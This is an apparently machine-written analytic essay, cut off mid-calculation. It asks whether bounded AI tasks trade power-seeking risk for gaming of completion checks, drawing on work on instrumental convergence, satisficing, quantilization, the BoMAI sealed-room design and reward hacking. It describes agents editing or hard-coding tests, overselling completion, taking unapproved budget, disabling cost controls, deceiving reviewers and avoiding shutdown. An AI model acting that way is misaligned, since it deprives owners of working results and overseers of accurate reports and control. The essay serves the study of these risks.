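# Whether bounded deliverables trade power-seeking risk for gaming of completion criteria

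## The claim and what it assumes

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a job over many steps, such as reading files, running commands, writing code and sending messages. The owner of an online shop might tell an agent to "increase this shop's revenue" or to "deliver a checkout page that passes these 40 tests". Each test is a small program that tries something on the page, such as paying with an expired card, and reports a pass or a fail. One line of thought in AI safety holds that choosing the checkout job trades one risk for another, because it gives the agent less reason to gather money, access and influence but more reason to get the 40 passes without building a page that works.

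The revenue instruction is an open-ended mandate, an assignment to increase some quantity with no level at which further increases stop counting. The checkout instruction is a bounded deliverable, an assignment that ends once one specified piece of work is accepted. The completion check is whatever decides that the work is done. Here it is the 40 tests, but elsewhere it may be a scoring program, a human reviewer, or only the agent's own report that it has finished. The check is a proxy for the owner's purpose, which here is for customers to be able to pay. No set of 40 tests covers everything that can go wrong when a stranger tries to pay, so a page can pass the check without serving the purpose. Gaming the check means passing it in a way that does not achieve the purpose.

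Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or freedom from shutdown beyond what the assignment permits. With present-day agents, the examples are fairly mundane. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents simulated office jobs that each contain a tempting shortcut. In one, an agent facing a cloud budget shortfall can move credits from another team without the required finance approval. In another, it can disable the cost controls that are about to end a training run. An agent that requests a bigger budget through the official form and gets it has not sought power in this sense, because it had permission.

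The usual reason to expect power-seeking from an agent with a harmless-sounding job is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. An agent seeking revenue and an agent seeking votes can both use a larger advertising budget, and neither can pursue its goal once someone switches it off. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the best-known statement of the thesis, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, combines two claims: that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue those means. The second claim does not automatically follow from the first. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Tarsney (2025),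 in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the thesis but suspects that it may predict little, since an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give.

These doubts matter for bounded work because a bound can only remove an incentive that was there. If an agent with the revenue mandate would have kept to its budget anyway, assigning the checkout job instead adds little safety, and any extra gaming outweighs that benefit.

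### Three propositions

The idea that limiting an AI's job limits its danger owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) contrasted artificial general intelligence (AGI) that carries out short-term goals identified by its users with AGI that plans for the long term and engages in "self-directed, open-ended operations". He suggested that the first kind might be safer. Arbital, the reference site that carried this work, defines a task in its entry *Task (AI goal)* as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible while working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, since every paperclip anywhere, at any future date, adds to the total. The checkout page fits the limit on space well, and the limit on time if the owner sets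 a deadline. The limit on effort is harder to meet, because an agent can nearly always do a little more to be surer that it has succeeded.

Even some arguments that agents generally tend to seek power allow for this exception. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal is, but concedes that a bounded agent, one that stops optimising once it reaches a threshold, may never take that disadvantage into account. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that agents that plan over a short period have weaker incentives to acquire resources that are useful only in the long run, although a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

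The claim that bounded deliverables trade one risk for the other goes well beyond this. It contains three propositions:

1. A bound lowers the agent's incentive to gather resources and influence.
2. A bound raises the pressure on the completion check, meaning the agent's incentive to get a pass by some route other than the work.
3. The added pressure on the check is the price of the lowered incentive to gather resources.

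The word "price" implies that the owner cannot have the safety without the gaming, so any measure against the gaming must give back some of the protection against power-seeking. That can be false even if a bound has both of the effects in the first two propositions. Suppose the owner moves the agent from the revenue mandate to the checkout job. The agent stops seeking advertising budget and starts writing code that merely satisfies the 40 tests. The owner then adds 20 held-out tests, which are tests of the page that the agent cannot see or run while working. If the gaming drops and the agent does not go back to seeking budget, the gaming came from a fault in the original check, and the owner has fixed it without losing the protection against power-seeking.

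Open-ended scores also invite gaming, which makes it harder to attribute gaming to the bound. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe an agent that steered a boat in the game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly but rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. The reward did not specify how many hits were enough. An agent given the revenue mandate could similarly book sham orders. Anyone who blames a bound for gaming therefore has to show that it produced more gaming than a comparable open-ended mandate would have, and a count of gaming on bounded tasks alone cannot show that.

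Both risks can also rise at once. An agent that cannot pass the tests honestly may look for the password to the server that runs them, which would be seeking power in order to game the check.

### Gaming and honest misses

Researchers' usual terms for gaming the check are "reward hacking" and "specification gaming". In the checkout job it can take three forms. The agent can claim completion early, saying that all 40 tests pass when it has run only a dozen. This is overselling, which means reporting work as more complete or better verified than the agent's evidence supports. The agent can also alter the tests, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Or it can leave the tests alone and build a page that passes all of them but misses the purpose, for example by skipping payment by phone because no test covers it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues,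 2026) gives a household example of meeting the letter of an assignment, in which a robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter could hide things in the wrong cupboards.

An honest miss is work that fails although the agent tried to do it and believed it was right. For example, the agent misunderstands how the card processor handles refunds, tests what it can, and delivers a page with a bug. If none of the 40 tests covers refunds, the page passes anyway. To the owner this looks just like gaming, because a page that passed the tests does not work. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes between false passes that arise passively from gaps in the tests and reward hacking, where the agent actively exploits something, for instance by fetching the known solution from the internet.

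Telling these apart takes evidence about what the agent did along the way. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, read the step-by-step records of attempts that had passed, and call a pass "unearned" when the solution does not reflect the ability that the task is supposed to measure. They count an unearned pass as a violation only if the record shows three things:

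- a mechanism: the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, or misrepresented its work;
- intent: the agent knowingly chose that mechanism, unless the act is deceptive by its nature;
- grade relevance: the mechanism affected the grade or the submitted answer, or the agent meant it to.

An unearned pass that lacks any one of these is recorded only as unearned, not as reward hacking. This distinction is usable but imprecise. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 attempts. They agreed on 34 when judging only whether the pass was legitimate, and on 31 when they also had to judge whether an unearned pass was reward hacking. The same researcher was stricter in every disagreement.

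Other studies define gaming differently. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, counts weakening an existing test as reward hacking. It does not count an empty submission, which suggests a lack of ability or a timeout. It also records when the agent writes tests that cannot fail, but does not treat them as proof of reward hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to the test files, even when the agent goes on to produce a correct answer. An owner who cares only about the page would overlook an edit in that case. These differences make rates of gaming hard to compare across studies.

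An honest exit is an accepted way for an agent to stop and report that it cannot complete the task as specified. If its employer doesn't provide one, an agent that discovers it cannot do the job can only fail the check or game it.

### Why companies want checkable work

Companies have commercial reasons to prefer deliverables with a check, apart from any safety benefit, because they can charge for each finished item. Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges $0.99 each time its Fin agent resolves a conversation. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more. Intercom therefore bills for a frustrated customer who gives up and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. This isn't evidence that Fin drives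 customers away on purpose, but it shows that, under Intercom's published pricing, a conversation can pass the completion check without the customer being helped.

This pricing model is spreading. Zendesk, another seller of customer-service software, also bills per "automated resolution". The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* describes a similar option for some of OpenAI's major customers.

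A check also settles whether the supplier has delivered. The automation company Pegasystems charges a fixed fee for each completed case, such as a claim, and its finance chief, Ken Stillwell, said pricing on completed work "cannot be disputed", according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Nobody can dispute that a case closed, but it may still have been handled badly.

Developers use the same kind of check to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. *The Verification Horizon* describes a pipeline that turns real code changes from GitHub into such tasks. For each change, the pipeline restores the project to its state before the fix. It keeps a set of tests only if they fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one, and the result of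 running them then serves as the reward. This approach is attractive because programs can build and run these tests in very large numbers. A goal such as "increase this shop's revenue" has no comparable test, because the result may arrive months later and also reflect the season and the competition.

### Assigned objectives and learned goals

Training complicates the claim because it gives a model goals before any customer gives it a job. Arbital's definition of a task describes a goal inside an AI, whereas a bounded deliverable is an instruction given to an AI. The shop owner controls that instruction but not the goals the agent acquired in training.

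Training rewards do not determine which goals a model learns. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set as every goal consistent with the rewards in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. A model rewarded whenever its code passed the tests may have learned to write working software or to make tests pass, or it may be a reward-seeker, a model that aims at what it believes its grader rewards, whatever its developers or users intended. If the tests are sound, all of these models score about the same. Training scores an agent over a stretch of activity called an episode, and a model could even learn a beyond-episode goal, one about what happens after the episode ends. Under some simplifying assumptions, Krakovna and Kramar prove that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown when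 it has the choice in a new situation.

Researchers disagree about how far real models drift from what their developers wanted. Thorstad describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys but, in a setting full of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that broadly trained systems go wrong in this way, since any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. His doubt is reasonable, but it rests partly on what GPT-4o told him in conversation, and a model that can explain a mistake may still make it when the mistake is rewarded. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) distinguish whether the verifier specifies the behaviour that developers want from whether the model develops internal objectives that diverge from the training objective. They add that power-seeking reasoning in a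 model's output does not establish that the model has a power-seeking goal.

So a bound on the assignment restrains an agent only to the extent that the agent's own goal is to complete the assignment. A model with that goal should have little use for the shop's resources once the page is accepted. But a model with an open-ended goal could build the same page, pass all 40 tests honestly, and have as much use for the shop's server passwords as before.

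## How a bound changes the value of extra resources

To build the checkout page, the shop owner's agent needs computing time, some money for test payments and access to the shop's code. A simple model shows how much of this it has reason to gather. Let r be the number of units of resources it holds, and let its chance of delivering an acceptable page be 1 − e^(−r), where e is about 2.718. With no resources it has no chance. One unit gives it a 63% chance, and each further unit removes 63% of whatever chance of failure is left. If delivery is worth V to the agent and each unit costs it c, its expected net gain is

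V(1 − e^(−r)) − cr

Acquiring more resources is worthwhile as long as V·e^(−r), the rate at which they add value, is greater than c. The best amount to hold is r = ln(V/c), where the two are equal and ln is the natural logarithm. If V is smaller than c, the agent should not start. With V = 100 and c = 1, the best amount is about 4.6 units, which gives a 99% chance of delivery. If the page is worth a hundred times as much (V = 10,000), the best amount only doubles, to about 9.2 units.

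If the agent has the revenue mandate instead, and each unit brings in 2 and costs 1, then every unit nets 1, however many the agent already has. The agent therefore never reaches a point where it should stop.

| Units already held | Chance of delivering the page | Worth of the next unit, V = 100 | Worth of the next unit, V = 10,000 | Worth of the next unit, revenue mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
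| 0 | 0% | 63 | 6,321 | 2 |
| 2 | 86% | 8.6 | 855 | 2 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.2 | 116 | 2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.43 | 43 | 2 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 0.008 | 0.78 | 2 |

Some of this contrast comes from the assumption that revenue keeps growing at the same rate. Advertising usually brings in less once a shop has reached the people most likely to buy. If revenue is instead 100 × ln(1 + r), the agent with the revenue mandate stops at 99 units. If the revenue at stake is a hundred times larger, it stops at 9,999 units, whereas the bounded agent's stopping point moved only from 4.6 to 9.2.

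A bounded deliverable limits how many resources an agent has reason to gather, but that limit can be high if the deliverable is hard to produce. If each unit raises the chance of delivery by only a hundredth as much, an agent with V = 10,000 and c = 1 should gather about 460 units.

### When extra resources cost nothing

The stopping point also depends on c, the cost as the agent weighs it. Even a very small cost keeps the stopping point low. With V = 100 and a cost of one millionth per unit, the best amount is still only about 18 units. But if the cost is exactly zero, every extra unit adds something, so the bounded agent has no finite stopping point either. The cost could be zero for some resources and not others. An agent might count the computing time it pays for out of its own budget, yet attach no cost to another team's idle servers.

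In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips would keep gathering resources even after it seemed to have finished. It could not be completely certain that it had succeeded, because it might have miscounted or have false memories. Checking again would make success slightly more probable, and more computers and sensors would allow better checks, so the AI would always do better to continue than to halt. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives a version with only ten paperclips. The number makes no difference, because by this stage the AI is gathering resources to become more certain rather than to make paperclips.

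Arbital makes the same point with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose the broom's goal looks properly bounded, in that it scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and can never score more than 1. But the broom maximises its expected score, and its camera or memory might be faulty, so the probability it assigns to the cauldron being full never reaches 1. Another bucket always raises that probability a little, so the broom keeps pouring until the 1 p.m. deadline and the workshop still floods.

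These stories depend on the agent caring only about eliminating the last small chance of failure. In the model, an agent with 10 units has a 0.005% chance of failure. With V = 100, all further resources together are worth less than 0.005 to it, so almost any competing concern would outweigh them.

A small risk of being switched off can be enough to deter a bounded agent from taking more resources. Suppose an agent with 5 units has a 99.3% chance of delivering. It could take over another team's servers, but there is a 1% chance that someone would notice and switch it off before it delivers. The takeover would lower its chance of success to at most 99%. An agent with the revenue mandate would accept the same risk if the servers raised its expected revenue by slightly more than 1%. Once the bounded agent has delivered the page, though, the risk no longer counts against another round of checking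 if switching the agent off would not undo the delivery.

A bound therefore has to be combined with a penalty that the agent assigns to effort, a level of success that it treats as good enough, or a limit on the means it can use. Lost time can serve as the penalty, since an agent with an hour to finish a checkout page cannot recover the time it would spend building a data centre.

### Stopping at good enough

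Arbital's fix is a threshold that lets the broom carry out any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. Scoring higher counts as no improvement, so there is no longer an endless series of better plans, each using more effort than the last. In the resource model, about 3 units are enough for a 95% chance of delivery, even when resources cost nothing.

However, a plan using 3,000 units also meets the threshold. As Arbital concedes, the broom could still flood the workshop, and the rule doesn't stop it from destroying the world after 1 p.m. The limit would also have to apply to every part of the system, because a component that tries to make the broom's memory as efficient as possible would be open-ended even if the broom's main goal was bounded.

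A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option above a threshold, and a maximiser is one that always looks for the best option. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that if a satisficer can rewrite itself, turning itself into a maximiser is an easy way to reach its threshold. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes does not, so becoming a maximiser gives an expected utility at least as high as remaining a satisficer. Rewriting itself is also easier than pursuing the threshold directly if the rewrite is simple and the direct plan is complicated.

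Readers of the post objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that remaining a satisficer might not meet the threshold, whereas becoming a maximiser would. In one reader's example, a game-show contestant wants an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected winnings before the toss are 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10, which raises the expectation to 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the game starts.

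The example works because the tenth paperclip has value for her and the threshold is only a rule about when to stop. If nothing above 9 counted, holding out would gain her nothing, and her expected score would be 8.5 either way. A checkout page that the owner either accepts or rejects is more like this capped case, so the game-show problem does not apply to it. Armstrong answered that an agent with a capped utility is already a maximiser and will obsessively count the paperclips it has, which is the same problem as in the broom example.

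Combining the two ideas avoids both problems. An agent that needs only a 95% chance of acceptance, and can get it by ordinary coding, has no reason to rewrite itself or keep checking. But it is indifferent among all the plans that reach 95%, including one in which it builds a maximising helper that keeps running after the page is finished. Another of Armstrong's readers raised this danger. The obvious way to choose between acceptable plans is to take the one that uses the fewest resources, but that amounts to a penalty on effort, and whoever builds the agent has to make sure the penalty covers every resource the agent might use.

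A later proposal, *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, replaces the threshold with an exact target. In its simplest form, the agent makes the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number. If the target is a 95% chance of acceptance, a plan that raises the chance to 99.99% misses it. This removes the reason to improve the odds past 95%, although an exact target alone would still allow an agent to reach 95% wastefully.

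### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how hard an agent searches for a good plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximiser that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. The more thoroughly such an agent searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that does well only because its goal left something out.

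Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as imitating human developers. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. Each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, and the rest are never chosen. If q is 1, the agent follows the base distribution unchanged. As q approaches zero, the agent approaches a maximiser over the actions that the base distribution allows.

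This limits how often any kind of bad behaviour can occur. Suppose human developers would use a colleague's password without permission in one job out of 100,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so in at most one job out of 1,000, even if stolen passwords always led to the best-scoring pages. A maximiser might do it every time. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected utility under a fixed limit on how many times as likely any action can become as in the base distribution.

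The ceiling applies equally to gaming. If one human developer in 10,000 would write code that recognises the test inputs, the quantilizer does so in at most one job out of 100. Lowering 1/q reduces performance, but it lowers the ceilings on both gaming and power-seeking. This counts against the idea that reducing one risk must increase the other.

A low ceiling is reassuring only if the harm it still allows is limited. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to doubt this for fully general, autonomous tasks, because even the actions that people demonstrate can have complex effects far beyond the job. If one action in a million leads to a catastrophe, the risk of making that action a hundred times as likely outweighs the benefit. Pure imitation avoids the increase, but according to the post, an imitator can in effect only work faster than people, not think better than they do.

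For a long job, the guarantee covers the whole plan only if the agent quantilizes over whole plans. If it picks each of five steps separately from the best tenth, some sequences of steps can become 100,000 times as likely as they were under the original distribution. Choosing among whole plans avoids this but requires a realistic distribution over complete ways of doing the job, which may not exist for work no person has done before.

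### Short episodes in a sealed room

Another approach leaves the agent a maximiser but makes outside resources useless to it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes one such design, BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses actions to maximise its reward in the current episode only. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI scores zero for any remaining steps.

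By the time BoMAI's words can influence anything outside, it has received all the reward it was working for, so outside money or influence would come too late to help. In the resource model, outside resources add nothing to its chance of success, whether or not they are free. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to instrumental convergence that would hold even if BoMAI knew everything.

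They also noticed a loophole. The agent has to learn how the world works, and it might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, whether or not the operator typed it. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory. To discourage beliefs of this sort, the design penalises models of the world that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. The proof that BoMAI ends up without outside ambitions rests on these assumptions:

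- The true description of the world is among the models that BoMAI considers. This forces it to consider so many that nobody could run the algorithm in practice.
- Among sufficiently accurate models, any in which outside events affect the episode's rewards needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Given these assumptions, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe. The theorem gives no date for this and does not cover the early episodes. The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that, among the better programs on a public leaderboard for game-like tasks, those built for larger environments used more memory, but they offer this only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

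Even in a sealed room, BoMAI has an incentive to give an operator who asks for a solution a convincing one, and a correct one only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they do not consider a deceived operator dangerous in this setting, so people can find the mistake and try again. For example, they suggest asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument that a proposal will fail.

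The room does not create the agent's incentive to convince its reviewer, though the agent may at first appear to have traded seeking power for gaming the reviewer. Outside the room, the same agent would still have that incentive, and it could also try to seize control of its own rewards, which is a way of gaming the check that requires power. The room prevents the agent from seizing its rewards but not from trying to convince the reviewer.

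Ordinary agents work under much looser conditions than BoMAI. The checkout agent has to reach a card processor over the internet, and its actions there take effect before its task ends. A deadline alone does not make it as constrained as BoMAI, because extra access gained in the first ten minutes can help it pass the tests in the last ten.

### What the power-seeking theorems cover

The resource model takes the agent's goal as given. Some mathematicians and philosophers have asked what can be predicted about an agent whose goal is unknown. Thorstad describes the best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and a discount rate between 0 and 1 determines how much it cares about later rewards. A reward ten steps away counts for about 0.1% of its full value at a rate of 0.5, and about 90% at a rate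 of 0.99.

Turner and colleagues consider every way of shuffling a set of rewards among the states. Suppose two actions each lead to a region the agent can't reach otherwise, and the first region contains a copy of every future available in the second. Then the first action is best under at least as many shufflings as the second is. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so most shufflings favour avoiding shutdown.

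This result holds for any discount rate, so a short horizon alone does not exempt an agent from it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the tendency to avoid shutdown extends to gathering resources at other agents' expense, and only for discount rates close to 1, where the distant future matters almost as much as the present. The conjecture does not cover an agent with one afternoon's work and no interest in anything later. The shuffling also describes this agent poorly once the owner has accepted the page. If only acceptance matters to the agent, all later states are equally good, and it gains nothing by staying switched on.

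*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to agents that do not maximise. Its simplest example is Pac-Man, who can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in four, because there are two fruits. The result depends on retargetability, which means that changing the goal can redirect the agent's choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Even a procedure that picks a final outcome at random tends to end up in the larger set. So if most of the plans that clear a satisficer's threshold use more resources than necessary, a satisficer that picks among them at random will usually pick one that does.

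An agent's time horizon can reverse the prediction. Turner and Tadepalli consider the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player starts in a room and has five possible actions. Suppose the player can survive only by climbing down the ladder. For most reward functions, a procedure that considers only the reward for its next action will choose one of the other four actions and die. A procedure that chooses based on what will be on the screen after 1,000 steps will usually stay alive and leave the room, because many more screens are available outside it. Turner and Tadepalli regard short-sighted agents as less worrying but also less useful.

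Whether an agent seeks more resources also depends on what it can reach. In the same game, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward can make it seek what lies beyond. A better explorer stays in the first room if the reward favours a key there, but leaves if the reward favours a sword several rooms away. Bounded deliverables differ in the same way. An agent has no reason to look further if it can finish a page with the files it already has, but it does if the page requires a live payment account.

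Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely to prefer it, and may accept some risk to get there. But real options are rarely so easy to compare, and which one offers more power can depend on the agent's goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers to rule out the bad one, which gives it a 100% chance of a good result instead of 92%. An agent happy with only one outcome prefers to make that one likelier, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%.

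An agent with an easy deliverable resembles the agent that is satisfied by nine outcomes out of ten, because almost any future in which the owner accepts the page will do. It has reason to guard against the few things that could go wrong, such as a server crash. The power to do this is more limited in kind than what an agent with the revenue mandate could use, but it can include preventing a shutdown until the work is finished.

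Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Most such agents would find that power tempting, unless their prospects without it are already very good or the drawbacks of seeking it are very large. A bounded deliverable can give an agent good prospects without such power. If the agent has a 99% chance of delivering the page, complete control over the world would add at most 1% of V. But if it has only a 20% chance of succeeding with the resources it has permission to use, control over everything that could go wrong is worth up to 80% of V. So a bound gives the least protection when the agent probably can't complete the work with those permitted resources.

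### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, shares Thorstad's doubt that agents will pursue whatever would be useful to them, and stresses that the pursuit itself has drawbacks. He gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind would only delay the milk. The resource model gives the same result, since delay makes c large. The example leaves open what the agent would do after the delivery, when further checking would no longer delay anything.

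Gallow also considers an agent with randomly chosen desires. In a single decision between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the options are. With more options or a series of decisions, some biases appear: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards actions that may give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards gathering resources or even towards survival. For example, an agent that favours having more choices later might prefer Russian roulette to a safe option if surviving would bring another choice and the safe option would not.

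Some people reply that gathering resources would have so little downside for a very intelligent agent that it would do it anyway. Gallow answers that a downside is just something the agent does not want, so nobody can say how small it is without knowing the agent's desires. This also limits how reassuring the resource model can be, because the shop owner cannot assume that the agent minds spending the shop's money or using another team's servers just because a person would.

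Thorstad objects more directly to the results of Turner and colleagues. He argues that the results are about avoiding shutdown, while the case for catastrophic risk depends on agents seeking enough power to disempower humanity. He also questions predicting an agent's behaviour by counting the states it can reach. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so adding pointless options would solve the problem. But if a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much the same as being switched off, then the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

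His last objection is that shuffling an agent's values does not show what the agent is likely to value. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. The opposite preference is equally easy to write down, but that does not mean he might easily have had it. Training, like upbringing, makes some values much more likely than others. This is a strong objection to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting goals, but it does not show that training produces the right values. The objection also applies to the resource model, because whether the checkout agent stops at 4.6 units depends on the cost that this particular agent attaches to taking more. Estimating that cost requires evidence about how the agent was trained and how it behaves.

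## Why effort moves to the completion check

In the resource model, an agent can earn V only by delivering an acceptable page. But if V depends on the 40 tests passing, the agent can also earn it by making them pass without delivering such a page. Bounding the deliverable does not remove that option, and it makes all of V depend on a single event, the tests passing.

### What a finite check leaves out

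The shop owner can only test for faults she thinks of. *The Verification Horizon* argues that people often can't state all their expectations until a counterexample shows them what they left out. The owner may not realise that the page has to work with a screen reader until a blind customer complains.

The Qwen Team also compares the available kinds of check. Tests are easy to run in large numbers and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what people want. A language model acting as a judge covers more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit it. Expert reviewers cover a lot and are hard to fool, but there are too few of them to check work at the scale training requires.

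Adding tests helps, but the number of things to test can grow faster than the number of tests. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) count the ways an agent's tools can interact. Five tools make 10 pairs, and 20 tools make 190. A pair can fail even when each tool works, for example if the agent charges a card before it checks whether the item is in stock. They prove that if spending on checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that the checks cover falls towards zero. However, this count does not weight possible failures by how much each would cost the owner, so forty well-chosen tests might still catch most of the faults that lose sales.

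In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of a proxy that can mislead. A policy, written π, is a rule for how the agent acts in each situation. J_true(π) is the total reward that the policy can expect by the true standard, and J_proxy(π) is what it can expect by the proxy. The proxy is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

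J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

An agent that switches from π to π′ improves its score and makes the real outcome worse. The paper gives the example of a robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and cares about them equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. If it is rewarded equally for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen.

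The 40 tests are hackable if the agent could produce a failing page that is better for the owner than some passing page. For example, one page might take payments perfectly but fail a test because of the wording of an error message, while another, rigged to pass every test, takes no payments.

A check can be hackable even if it never passes a worse page while failing a better one. Suppose an excellent page is worth 10 to the owner and a barely adequate one is worth 4, and both pass. A broken page is worth nothing and fails. An agent that always delivers the barely adequate page passes every time, but its work is worth only 4. An agent that delivers the excellent page four times in five, and a broken one otherwise, passes only 80% of the time, but its work is worth 8 on average. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can use any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy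 is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies the same. For a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies exist.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their definition also counts a proxy as hackable if it only fails to reward some good behaviour that the agent would never have found. The definition applies equally to the revenue mandate, since revenue is a proxy for a healthy business. Hackability therefore shows that gaming is possible under either assignment, but not that a bound makes it more likely.

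### Effort follows measurement

Economists have long studied the same problem in people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask principal–agent analyses*, considered jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measured part draws effort away from the rest. Critics of paying teachers by test scores, for instance, feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and drill the basic skills in the exams instead. In another example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not how courteous or careful the contractor is. If the job is worthless without courtesy and care, the best contract in their model is a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, provided the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus.

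Wang and Huang apply this result to AI agents. In their model, an agent's effort depends partly on the score and partly on the owner's purpose, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 on the score. Suppose a page has two equally important qualities, the tests reward only one, and each quality grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. Given ten hours, the owner would want five spent on each. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends eight hours on the tested quality and two on the other, and the page is worth about 5% less than with an even split. If λ is 0.9, the agent spends 9.9 hours on the tested quality and the loss is about 23%.

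Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a bug that developers can correct. But the size of the problem depends heavily on λ. When λ is 0.1, the loss in this example is only about 0.1%, too little for an owner to notice. The behaviour in the model is also milder than most of what people call reward hacking, since an agent can neglect an untested quality without deceiving anyone.

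### A pass worth 100

Rigging the tests is a different sort of decision, because the agent chooses between doing the work and faking it. Suppose a pass is worth 100 to the agent. Honest work passes with probability 0.9 and costs 20 in effort, so its expected value is

0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70

Gaming passes with probability 0.95 and costs only 5, but there is a 0.3 chance that the owner later finds out and imposes a penalty of 100. Its expected value is

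0.95 × 100 − 5 − 0.3 × 100 = 60

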